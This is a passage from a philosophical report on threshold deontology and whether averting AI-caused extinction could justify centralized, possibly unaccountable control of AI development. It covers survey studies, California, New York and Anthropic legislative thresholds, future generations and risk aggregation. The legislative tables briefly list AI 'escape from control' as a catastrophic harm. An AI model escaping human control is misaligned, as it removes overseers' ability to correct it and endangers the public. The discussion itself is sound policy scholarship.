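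Ellis accepts, for the sake of argument, that wrongness can fade like this, but he says it doesn't help. People can't point to the exact boundary between red and orange, but they agree that it isn't in the middle of blue, and for colours their agreement settles the matter. In his murder series, "somewhere between 50 and 60" needs a justification just as much as "56" does. Agreement wouldn't justify either answer, because a person has to be able to say that everyone around them is wrong about morality.

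He is right that vagueness doesn't explain where a threshold lies, but most moral ideas can't meet that demand either. Nobody can derive how much a rich person should give to charity or how much risk a driver may impose on pedestrians, yet few people conclude that it is impossible to give too little or drive too fast. A vague threshold would be enough for extinction if everyone's death is clearly beyond it. The argument from incommensurability is more serious, because if deaths cannot be weighed against the wrongness of an act, no number of deaths could outweigh it.

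Moore's chapter in the volume that Hurd edited addresses the related complaint that thresholds are foreign to deontology and that its defenders added them only to escape counterexamples. He argues that whether the complaint is right depends on how constraints defeat consequences in ordinary cases, well below any threshold. Joseph Raz described one way they might, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "protected reason". Such a reason counts in favour of following the rule and also excludes reasons for breaking it, much as an order excludes a soldier's own opinion of the plan. If constraints work this way, it is hard to explain why there would be a threshold, since a reason that is excluded when five lives are at stake should still be excluded when five billion are.

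Moore's own view is that the most stringent obligation always prevails. A threshold then needs no special explanation, because a duty that is outweighed when two lives are at stake may well prevail when two million are. But according to the encyclopedia, weighing constraints against outcomes risks removing what made the constraints distinctive. Moore also admits that "stringency" needs a definition that does not simply call whichever duty prevails the more stringent one. So he has a good reply to the charge that thresholds are an afterthought, but he does not yet have a way to determine where a threshold lies.

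### Asking people

Cook would replace the single threshold with a range and locate it by asking people. Below the range, everyone must obey the constraint. Within it they may either obey or infringe, and above it they must infringe. The range begins where people, on average, start to feel unsure, and ends where they are sure again. In Ellis's series, it might run from Act 50 to Act 100. Cook concedes that deaths and wrongs have no common scale, but says that threshold deontology is supposed to describe commonsense morality, so using common sense to locate its thresholds is not arbitrary.

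Alexander has said that even if almost everyone's intuition settled on 56, he would still want to know why that should decide anything. Cook replies that no deeper explanation is needed. That may satisfy someone who only wants to describe what people think, but it is much less satisfying to someone whose liberty depends on the answer and who wants to know why everyone else's average should count against them.

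The proposal is also poorly suited to centralized control of AI. Cook lets each culture have its own thresholds, but a worldwide authority would govern all cultures, including those where people thought the threshold had not been met. Cook sets aside the intuitions of absolutists and strict consequentialists as contrary to common sense, although they are two of the main parties to the dispute. Surveying people also gives them no control over those in charge.

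In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran four studies, one in two parts, to test whether people judge as threshold deontology predicts. The 1,593 participants who passed attention checks rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that someone should carry out a plan that would kill some people to save others.

The first study, with 110 people, used a bare description of a terrorist attack. A man called Harry could save a group only through a plan that required a bystander's death. The size of the group varied between participants.

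| Harry's plan | Average rating | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| 2% chance of killing 1, to save 2 | 2.04 | 82% |

A strict consequentialist should approve of all four plans, and an absolutist about killing should reject at least the first three. If everybody were one or the other, approval would be about the same for each of those three. Instead it nearly tripled across them, which means many people must be counting lives without thinking that even a small gain is enough.

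The plans in the first two rows both save one more person than they kill, yet people liked the first much less. To test whether the difference between the numbers saved and killed matters, the second study kept the ratio fixed at two saved for each one killed and varied the difference: killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200. Among 135 people, the average ratings were −0.16, 0.00 and 0.27, which are statistically indistinguishable. A repeat of the test with 129 more people used a fuller story, in which Bob can destroy a stray missile heading for a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. The ratings were 2.00, 2.30 and 1.85. Neither sample was large enough to detect a small effect, but any effect of the difference must be much weaker than that of the ratio.

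The simple formula A − C > T, which subtracts the harm an act causes from the harm it averts, therefore matches people's judgements badly. It also justifies large-scale killing too readily. Killing a million people to save two million easily passes the threshold because the difference is a million lives, whereas a ratio treats this as no better than killing one to save two. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that a ratio may be preferable because killing 100 to save 200 looks like a hundred separate trades of one life for two.

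A ratio also helps with a third case of Alexander's. The police torture a terrorist's brother and sister to save 100 hostages, when saving 100 lives is enough to justify torturing one person but not two. Alexander asks whose rights the police have violated. If the threshold is 100 lives saved for each victim, they have violated the rights of both siblings, because torturing two people would have to save 200 lives to be justified.

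The third and fourth studies varied the probability of harm. In the third, with 616 people, the missile was certain to hit but the explosion might not kill anyone. Participants treated a 1% chance of killing 100 people much like the certainty of killing one. In the fourth, with 603 people, Bob's action was certain to kill, but the missile might have missed anyway. When the missile was certain to hit, 84% thought he should act. When it had a 1% chance of hitting a group 100 times as large, only 40% did, although the expected number of lives saved was the same. People are much more reluctant to do a certain wrong to remove an uncertain danger, which is what many proposals for controlling AI would involve.

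These results don't establish a threshold. In the bare story, killing one person to save two got an average rating close to zero; in the missile story, the same numbers got 2.00. Changing the story moved opinion about as much as raising the number saved from two to 100. This may partly be because the missile story involves a different constraint, since Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, while Bob's would work just as well if the field were empty. But that would still mean there is no single threshold. Each participant also rated only one plan, so the studies show how group opinion shifts but not where any individual's threshold lies.

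The researchers say that an act is not permissible merely because most people think so. They treat such judgements as evidence to be weighed against general principles. The judgements they collected are good evidence about killing small numbers of people. But they did not ask about domination or about saving more than 500 people, so the responses about Bob's missile give only weak support for conclusions about a world authority.

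### How law picks a number

Ellis thinks we should set moral thresholds the way legislators set legal ones. Legislators have to pick a number whether or not philosophers can justify it. The aim of the law narrows the choice to a sensible range, and they pick a point within it. For example, a speed limit of 70 miles an hour could just as well have been 68, but not 7. The exact number is arbitrary, and people generally accept that.

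Three American measures have set numerical thresholds for AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most advanced) will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it to follow California's law.

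The third is Anthropic's draft federal bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the company confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft, after Politico reported on it.

| | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Causes that count | What the number triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
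| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | The same kinds of weapon; acts by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be crimes if a person did them | A ban on deployment where the risk is unreasonable |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control | A court order against release or use |

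Under the draft bill, the threat must also be imminent. Evaluators from a Commerce Department registry would examine the laboratories, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

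Critics object both to the number and to who wrote it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the proposal is autocratic, lets technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable and puts a price on human life. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, objects that the proposal would give AI laboratories a great deal of discretion. Anthropic replies that the draft follows its published Advanced AI Framework and contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but this does not explain why the number is 50.

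The complaint about body counts is only partly fair, because a threshold for an emergency order doesn't make 49 deaths acceptable. But the draft would stop every other federal agency from suspending a model, so a product that was going to kill 49 people might stay on sale while its victims' families looked for another remedy. Dividing $1 billion by 50 puts the price on life at $20 million per person, though the draft treats death and serious injury equally.

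The $1 billion figure doesn't distinguish between damage that ruins one town and damage that costs every American about $3. The philosopher Samantha Brennan, whose work Cook discusses, holds that a loss counts towards overriding someone's rights only if it is serious enough for the person who would suffer it. On her view, no number of headaches could justify a murder, and the $3 losses would count for nothing against a serious constraint. Cook disagrees and thinks that even a million headaches count a little. On either view, preventing $1 billion in damage could reasonably justify taking a product off the market, but it is a very poor reason to give anyone unchecked power.

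A threshold of 50 deaths is surprisingly high compared with the philosophers' numbers. Thomas Nagel also used 50 as an illustration, but he was writing about deliberately killing an innocent person. If the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, a judge should be able to stop the sale of software to prevent far fewer deaths than would justify a murder, and regulators do recall cars and medicines over a handful of deaths. The drafters probably chose 50 to limit the power of officials, who may make mistakes or enjoy using it, rather than to reflect how bad a court order is. For that reason alone, a legal threshold can sensibly be higher than the moral one.

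Law therefore shows that an arbitrary number can work, but someone who cares about domination should not accept all of Ellis's advice. He wants to treat moral requirements as continuous with legal ones and to give up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves. The non-domination objection would then protect people only as far as the system's aims required, and whoever wrote the rules would choose the number. The complaint that an AI company drafted its own threshold would apply equally to a world authority that did the same.

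### Does extinction settle the matter?

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, which is 160 million times the figure in Anthropic's draft and 8 million times the thousand lives in the encyclopedia's torture example. It also easily passes Brennan's test, since everyone would lose their life. If the only question is whether extinction is bad enough, disputing where the threshold lies seems pointless.

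Extinction would meet almost any threshold stated as a number of lives, unless someone set the number absurdly high. One difficulty is Ellis's claim that wrongs and deaths have no common scale, which, if true, would apply to 8 billion deaths as much as to eight. But few people can believe that nothing could ever justify breaking a moral rule, and Ellis himself finds it excessively hard to believe. He thinks we can be surer that some middle position is right than that any of the theories is.

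The other difficulty is harder to dismiss. If the ratio of people saved to people wronged is what matters, the size of an extinction no longer guarantees that it meets the threshold, because a worldwide authority would dominate everyone. It would save 8 billion people by dominating 8 billion, which is one life saved for each person dominated. In the first experiment, most people rejected killing 99 to save 100, a ratio only slightly better. Being dominated is usually much less bad than being killed, so a one-to-one ratio may be enough. Whether it is depends on how bad the domination would be, which can't be determined from the number of deaths.

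Roman jurists defended slavery as an exchange of freedom for life. Commanders who could have killed their captives sold them instead, and the *Digest* of Justinian derives *servus*, slave, from *servare*, to save. Republican theorists are not persuaded, and one good reason is that the commander could have let the captive go. Similarly, a defender of a world authority over AI has to show that no gentler measure would prevent extinction. If none would, a power that people can tolerate and may one day remove is worth accepting to save each person's life. People could reasonably disagree about whether to accept something close to slavery for the same reason.

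Where the threshold lies also matters for every danger short of extinction, such as an AI-designed disease that might kill 10,000 people, or 300 million. If officials can say only that the threshold is somewhere below the death of everyone, they will find it easy to keep intervening.

### The people who would never be born

The count so far includes only people now alive, but extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. To separate these two losses, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would end a history that might otherwise have continued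 for a very long time. Anyone who counts only deaths has to disagree and treat extinction as only slightly worse than the war with survivors.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that many of our choices matter most for their effect on the far future. Even the most cautious of their main estimates is about 100 trillion future people, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. They use a principle called stakes-sensitivity to get from what would be best to what people ought to do. An early version of it said that when the stakes are very high, constraints and personal freedoms tend to be insignificant in comparison, so people should do what is best.

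That would defeat the non-domination objection, but the 2021 version of the paper limits the principle to cases where the stakes are very high, acting violates no serious constraint and the personal sacrifice is small. Giving money to prevent pandemics meets these conditions, but setting up an unaccountable world authority doesn't, because the constraint against domination is clearly serious. A defender of central control who relies on the principle therefore needs the earlier, stronger version.

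Andreas Mogensen argued against that version in *Staking Our Future* (2019), partly by using Parfit's non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, so within a few generations they change who exists. A future person whose life is worth living can't complain that an earlier policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Extinction is an extreme case because it would leave nobody to complain. Mogensen accepts that one future can be better than another, but he doubts that this is enough to oblige us to bring it about when doing so makes nobody better off than they would otherwise have been.

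A defender can reply with Richard Yetter Chappell's argument in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017) against the common belief that we have strong reason to prevent miserable lives but none to create happy ones. He thinks this belief loses its appeal on reflection and is not part of mature common sense. If he is right, something of value can be lost even when no one exists to complain, and the loss of 100 trillion good lives could be an enormous reason to prevent extinction.

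The two positions are closer than they look, because Mogensen can agree that we have some reason to want future people to exist. They disagree about whether such a reason can override a constraint. Hardly anyone would allow killing one innocent person to cause a thousand extra happy people to be born, although many would allow killing one to save a thousand people who already exist. This suggests that people who would otherwise never be born count for much less against a constraint than people who would otherwise die, even if they count for something.

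However, the end of all future generations differs somewhat from a shortage of extra births. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do now, from cancer research to writing novels, would lose its point if they knew that nobody would come after them. Part of the loss would therefore fall on people already alive, and the non-identity problem is no objection to counting that part.

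A defender of central control over AI can usually leave open whether future generations count. The feared catastrophe would come within decades and kill people who are already alive, so the defender can cite 8 billion deaths. Future generations become important when the chance of extinction is so small that the defender must multiply it by a vast number of lives, or when saving one life for each person dominated seems too little to justify control.

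In the second case, including future people may not help. If central control became a permanent tyranny, they would count on both sides of the ratio, as lives made possible and as people dominated. The non-identity problem also applies differently to the two sides. People who are never born are not there to be wronged, but people born under a tyranny have a complaint even if they owe their existence to it, just as a child born into slavery has a grievance even if its parents met on the plantation.

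## When extinction is possible but not certain

Philosophers usually state thresholds for cases in which everyone knows what will happen. Janik, for example, knows that the nuclear devices will go off unless he kills the bystander. But nobody knows that advanced AI will kill everyone, and central control would at best make that less likely. A defender of central control therefore has to explain how a threshold stated in deaths applies to a chance of deaths.

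In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar calls an act objectively permissible if it is permissible given all the facts, and subjectively permissible if it is permissible given the agent's imperfect information. If a firefighter burns off dry undergrowth when nobody has reason to expect the wind to change, and the wind then blows the fire towards a town, the burn is objectively wrong but may still be subjectively permissible. A government that bans superintelligence may never learn whether the ban saved anyone, so it can only aim at subjective permissibility. For now, this report assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, although in reality they don't.

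### Multiplying deaths by probability

The simplest method is to count expected deaths, which means multiplying the number of people who would die by the probability that they will. Let N be the number of people alive and d the amount by which a measure lowers the probability of extinction. Leaving aside the harm that the measure itself causes, it is permissible if

d × N > T,

where T is the threshold. With 8.2 billion people and a threshold of 1 million deaths, d has to be more than 1 in 8,200, or about 0.012 percentage points.

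A very small reduction in extinction risk would meet the threshold of a million lives. If the risk is 10%, which is less than Hubinger's estimate, a measure that lowered it to 9.9% would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths, about eight times the threshold. A constraint that gives way only for a million lives would therefore seldom stop anyone here, because nearly any measure that worked at all would pass.

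A threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong gives more varied results. The table uses the same invented thresholds as the earlier comparison of the three forms of control.

| Form of control | Threshold in deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Court order against one model | 10,000 | 1 in 820,000 |
| Licensing with monitoring | 1 million | 1 in 8,200 |
| Single worldwide authority | 1 billion | 1 in 8.2, or about 12 percentage points |

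On these figures, a worldwide authority that eliminated a 10% risk would prevent 820 million expected deaths, which is still below the threshold. Eliminating a 15% risk would prevent 1.23 billion, and the authority would be permissible. The constraint therefore keeps some force against the gravest form of control, but whether it holds depends on whether the risk is 10% or 15%, and few people could tell those two forecasts apart.

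In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) applies the same multiplication to constraints. If the reason against an act that is certain to infringe a constraint has weight W, the reason against an act that has a probability p of infringing it has weight p × W. Suppose a licensing scheme has a one-in-five chance of escaping its checks. Its threshold falls from 1 million to 200,000, so a cut of 1 in 41,000 in the risk of extinction is enough to meet it. A republican should define p as the chance that the scheme escapes its checks, not the chance that officials abuse it.

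Deontologists have been wary of this arithmetic. People often defend it by saying that anyone who maximizes expected value will do best in the long run. Lazar, a deontologist, rejects that defence because deontologists deny that good results always justify the means. The defence is especially weak for extinction, which can happen only once and leaves no long run to average over. But Lazar thinks deontologists can keep the arithmetic without this defence, since the numbers can represent how strongly all our reasons, including constraints, support an outcome. He also describes an argument by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne that a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of something should matter equally whether it is from 10% to 11% or from 90% to 91%. If they are right, lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% matters as much as lowering it from 1% to zero.

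Tarsney (2018) argues in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a deontologist who accepts expected values gives up most of what makes deontology distinctive. Ryazanov and colleagues found that ordinary people's judgements about the stray missile don't follow expected value either.

Counting future people can also make a threshold too easy to meet. If the count includes 100 trillion of them, a threshold of 1 million expected deaths requires cutting extinction risk by only 1 in 100 million, and a far-fetched story about a new invention might be enough to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses the word "fanaticism" for the view that even a tiny probability can outweigh a certainty if the stakes are high enough. Counting only people now alive reduces this problem, because a one-in-a-million cut in risk then prevents only 8,200 expected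 deaths, well below the threshold.

### A minimum probability

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to count a catastrophe's expected deaths only if its probability reaches some minimum, such as 1%. This rule should appeal to anyone who worries about domination. A government that wants more power can always describe a danger with a 1 in 8,000 chance, and its critics will struggle to show that the true figure is 1 in 9,000. A 1% minimum gives the critics a better chance of winning the argument.

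The drawback of a minimum probability is an abrupt change at the cut-off. If the risk of extinction is 0.99%, the 81 million expected deaths get no weight, but at 1% all 82 million are counted. Tarsney describes a similar worry about promises. It would be strange if someone with a 27% chance of having promised to help a friend did nothing wrong by going to a game instead, while someone with a 28% chance was strictly forbidden to go. With AI, a slight revision to a forecast could change a world authority from forbidden to required. A vague minimum would make the change less abrupt, but it would leave officials free to decide whether the risk had reached it.

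The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further objections to ignoring small probabilities. One is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If AI has a 0.4% chance of killing everyone with an engineered disease, a 0.4% chance with weapons and a 0.4% chance in some way nobody has thought of, each risk is below the minimum, but together they come to about 1.2%. Small risks also accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year is below the minimum each year, but it adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

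Applying the minimum to the total risk, from every cause and over the whole period the authority would last, answers both objections, but it does little to protect people from weak measures. If the total risk is 10%, a licensing scheme that lowers it by only 0.02 percentage points would prevent 1.64 million expected deaths and qualify. If the minimum applies to the reduction instead, twenty measures that each lower the risk by half a percentage point would all fail to qualify, even if together they eliminated the risk.

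Tarsney tries to derive a non-arbitrary cut-off from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another when it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, he has tickets to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. He ranks keeping a promise above every other outcome and breaking one below every other outcome. If he made no promise, he would rather watch the game than paint. When the chance that he promised is 50%, painting and going to the game are equally likely to turn out at least as well as a game he was free to enjoy. But painting might also keep a promise and can't break one, so it stochastically dominates, which rules out the game. When the chance is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of turning out at least that well, against 49% for painting, so painting no longer dominates.

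The 50% cut-off is therefore not arbitrary, but it applies to the chance of *doing* wrong. It could rule out a government licensing scheme that is as likely as not to infringe an absolute constraint against domination. It doesn't determine how likely extinction must be before that constraint can be overridden. Tarsney also treats the cut-off as the least that morality requires, since a judge who thinks there is a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent should plainly not convict.

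A third approach puts a ceiling on how much saving lives can count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. An act certain to kill an innocent person is then never permitted, but one with up to a 10% risk of doing so is permitted if it saves enough others. An absolutist about domination could use the same approach to permit a licensing scheme that would almost certainly stay under control. But a ceiling means that extra lives eventually stop mattering. For some large number of people, a given chance of saving them would be better than a 1% smaller chance of saving any larger number. That is hard to believe if all the lives are worth the same.

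### Twenty laboratories

Suppose that twenty laboratories are building advanced AI and each adds 0.005% to the risk of extinction, or 410,000 expected deaths. If the threshold is 1 million expected deaths, the government may not take control of any single laboratory. But together the twenty add about 0.1%, or 8.2 million expected deaths, so the government may take control of them all. Even three laboratories together exceed the threshold, at 1.23 million expected deaths. Whether the government may take control of those three therefore depends on whether it issues one decree covering them all or a separate order for each.

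This is the opposite of what anyone who cares about domination should want, because the government can justify a sweeping power more easily than a narrow one. Companies could also exploit the rule. A laboratory that adds 0.02% to the risk, or 1.64 million expected deaths, could escape control by splitting into four subsidiaries.

Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right". If it is wrong to do A whether or not one does B, and wrong to do B whether or not one does A, then it is wrong to do both. In his example, a donor thinks that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of modest help to the poor, provided the chance of getting it is high enough. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance of producing a masterpiece that is just below the cut-off. Giving to either one looks like a mistake, but giving to both looks like the best use of the money.

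The better-known version of the problem is the reverse. In a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. You may shoot a murderer but not someone who has no idea of the danger. Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and that chance is 8% for each skier. Then you may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 15%, so it seems you may not shoot both. It would be absurd if whether you may shoot both depended on whether you used one bullet or two.

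One response is to judge each act in light of the others, so that risks count towards a running total. Huemer applies this idea to criminal trials. A court system that hears millions of cases will almost certainly punish some innocent people, however strict its standard of proof. If every conviction used up part of a fixed allowance of risk, juries would have to demand more and more evidence over time, and a defendant's fate could depend on how many people the same jurors had already convicted. A running total is less absurd for laboratories, since regulators could sensibly cap total risk as they cap pollution, but the twentieth laboratory could still object that it was no more dangerous than the first.

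In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply to Jackson and Smith that a constraint can rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. On their view, neither skier has a sufficient objection, because each faces at most an 8% chance of being shot while innocent and no single person faces the combined 15% chance. You may therefore shoot both, with as many bullets as you like.

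Huemer challenges limits on individual risk by imagining a soldier who can end a war in one of three ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 people inside are innocent. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If no individual may face more than a 10% risk, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, imagines a driver whose trip to buy running shoes will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere on Earth. Each person's risk is only 1 in 7 billion, but the driver should clearly stay at home.

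The reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch also doesn't fit extinction well. It works when different acts endanger different people, but every laboratory endangers the same 8.2 billion. Each of us faces a risk of 1 in 20,000 from one laboratory and about 1 in 1,000 from all twenty, and can object to the total risk without adding our complaint to anyone else's. The same approach supports the opposite conclusion when applied to the companies, because each can object that controlling it would prevent only 410,000 expected deaths. If all twenty objections succeed, the government has to leave everyone exposed to the total risk.

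Tarsney would judge each choice separately and derive the status of a series of acts from the status of each act. If the government can issue an order to each laboratory, it faces twenty choices. Each order is wrong, so issuing all twenty is wrong, even in a single document. But if the government can only cut off the supply of chips to all twenty laboratories at once, it faces a single choice with 8.2 million expected deaths at stake, and it may go ahead. The government would therefore be allowed to restrict the laboratories if it could only act on them all together, but not if it could act on each one separately. Tarsney admits that his view has an extremely counterintuitive result of this kind for the skiers, and argues that an absolutist has to accept something at least as bad.

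He argues for this with a chain of cases. If one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent to save ten people, then a thousand strangers may each do the same, although someone innocent will almost certainly die. One person may then run the same thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. It can hardly matter whether the button is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, or whether the person pressing it knows their names. By the end of the chain, one person may kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of the steps, while a threshold deontologist can accept the conclusion.

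In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves a more general result about absolutist theories that fix in advance how risky an act may be, without comparing the act with its alternatives. No such theory can give a verdict on every act, forbid some merely risky acts, permit others, and treat morally equivalent acts alike all at once. Lee-Stronach argues that other forms of absolutism can avoid this problem by using less orthodox rules for risk.

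A simpler source of the puzzle about the laboratories is that the threshold stays at 1 million however many companies the government controls. If controlling each company is a separate infringement with its own threshold, controlling twenty has to prevent 20 million expected deaths, and 8.2 million is not enough. The answer is then the same whether the government issues one decree or twenty orders. But perhaps the main wrong is setting up an unchecked authority. Most of the wrong then occurs before the authority issues its first order, and adding a twentieth laboratory makes it only slightly worse, so it is reasonable to credit the authority with all the deaths it would prevent. This fits the non-domination objection better, since that objection is to the power and not to the individual orders. It also gives officials a reason to ask for broad powers, because a broad power prevents more deaths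 for roughly the same wrong.

### Refusing to multiply

Tenenbaum thinks these puzzles arise because deontologists have borrowed a method that doesn't suit their theory, which is to multiply the probability of a wrong by its badness. Multiplying makes sense for someone who is trying to produce as much of some value as possible. But a deontologist who says that lying is wrong because it shows disrespect is not trying to maximize respect, so it is unclear what a 10% chance of disrespect multiplied by its badness would measure.

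Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply to kinds of act, and that risk changes which kind of act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering someone's life and imposing a trivial risk are three different kinds of act. A deontologist might hold that people must not kill, may endanger others only to secure a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small benefits. The boundaries between these kinds are vague and depend on more than probability. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car may be in more danger than someone he fires at from ten metres away, yet only firing at someone counts as endangering them.

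This allows probability to matter without a formula. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a truck driver can reach a famine-stricken town in time only by crossing fields where children often play out of the driver's sight. The driver may not cross. But during the harvest, when the children are strictly forbidden to enter the fields, the driver should cross, because doing so no longer counts as seriously endangering children.

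Tenenbaum also expects that a series of acts will sometimes differ morally from its parts. Setting up a system of criminal justice is a different act from holding a trial, and declaring war differs from fighting a battle. By the same reasoning, creating an authority over all AI development is a different act from issuing twenty orders, and judging it differently is not paradoxical. This isn't true of every series, since firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no better than firing one loaded gun.

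An objector who treats non-domination as a constraint has good reason to prefer this approach, because it doesn't assign unchecked power a number that a large enough population can always outweigh. But it gives officials less guidance. Building a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone surely counts as endangering them. A laboratory that adds a 0.005% chance might be endangering everyone or imposing a trivial risk, and Tenenbaum's rules don't determine which. He also relies on people finding out the facts before they act, as a host can ask whether a guest is vegetarian, but nobody can find out whether a superintelligence will be safe by asking it in advance.

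### Stopping people who impose risks

So far the argument has depended on the assumption that restraining a laboratory infringes a constraint, which only a catastrophe can override. Nozick's chapter on risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* gives reason to doubt this. Nozick asks when people may forbid an act that might violate someone's rights, and when they must allow it as long as the person responsible pays for any harm. Fear is one reason to forbid some acts outright. If anyone could break another person's arm and then pay compensation, people would live in fear of attack, and nobody would compensate those who were frightened but never attacked. Extinction is a stronger reason, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

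Nozick also considers the view that an act violates a person's rights when the expected harm to that person passes a fixed level. He sees that this conflicts with the traditional view of rights, on which stealing even a penny is a violation. If even the smallest certain harm counts, it is hard to explain why a small expected harm should be acceptable. He does not find a cut-off, but he does not conclude that people must accept every risk.

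Nozick's "principle of compensation" sets out when people who forbid someone to do something risky must compensate that person. His main example is an epileptic whose driving would endanger others. Driving is a normal part of most people's lives, so those who stop him in order to be safer must make up for the disadvantage, which might mean paying for taxis. They owe nothing for stopping someone from playing Russian roulette on a stranger or using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because these are not normal activities that nearly everyone else remains free to do. The compensation covers only the disadvantage a person suffers compared with a normal life, not everything the person might have gained.

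Training a frontier AI system looks more like the dangerous manufacturing process than like driving, so under Nozick's principle a government could forbid it without compensating the company for lost profits. But Nozick admits that much depends on how we classify actions, and a company could describe training as running software on its own computers, which nearly everyone does. That description becomes more accurate as the computers needed for training get smaller. If inspectors had to restrict ordinary machines, their owners would be like the epileptic who is forbidden to drive, and everyone made safer would owe them compensation.

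A narrow veto may therefore need no catastrophe exception. A company has no right to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, so stopping it overrides no right that a catastrophe would be needed to outweigh. Aviation regulators who ground an unsafe aircraft don't have to show that a million lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a suitable test from Sven Ove Hansson: exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. AI companies can say that everyone will share in the cures and the wealth, but they would have to show it, and the people exposed could reasonably ask for a say in the decision.

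This argument justifies less than many advocates of central control want. It applies only to people who impose the risk, so it gives no reason to search the computers of people who impose none. It permits a government to stop a dangerous project, but does not give the government a right to decide, without appeal, who may build what. The ordinary case for preventing serious risks can support a veto that is accountable to courts and voters, so the exception is needed only for a veto that is not.

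### Improbable domination and improbable extinction

A defender of central control may accuse republicans of inconsistency. Republicans count a slave with a kind master as unfree, even though the master will almost certainly never interfere. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of interference matters so much, they can hardly dismiss a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that concern with improbable interference made republicanism absurd. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, quotes Gaus's example of a former Soviet general in Ukraine who secretly kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby during the 1990s. Gaus had never heard of the general and had nothing to do with him. He accepted that the missiles made him a little less secure, but thought it ridiculous to say that they made him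 less free, or that he became freer when the general gave them up. Pettit describes a tradition on which any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom, and on that view the general seems to have made Gaus less free.

Some republicans reply that domination requires a social relationship, in which people adjust their behaviour to what the powerful person might do. Bryan disagrees, because a person can be at someone's mercy without knowing it, and accepts that the general makes people less free. Bryan considers this result useful because distant threats reveal gaps in the institutions that protect people, such as poor tracking of old weapons and weak cross-border law enforcement, and governments can close those gaps.

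The charge of inconsistency fails as it stands, because republicans object to the kind master's power to interfere, which is certain, even though he is unlikely to use it. Pettit makes a related distinction, which Bryan calls "bounded probabilism". Republicans object to the mere possibility that someone who already holds unchecked power will use it, but they worry about unchecked power that might arise in future only if it is likely enough to arise. A republican can therefore apply a minimum probability to dangers that do not yet exist, including superintelligence, without contradiction. The republican will still have to defend that minimum, which will have the same abrupt cutoff as any other.

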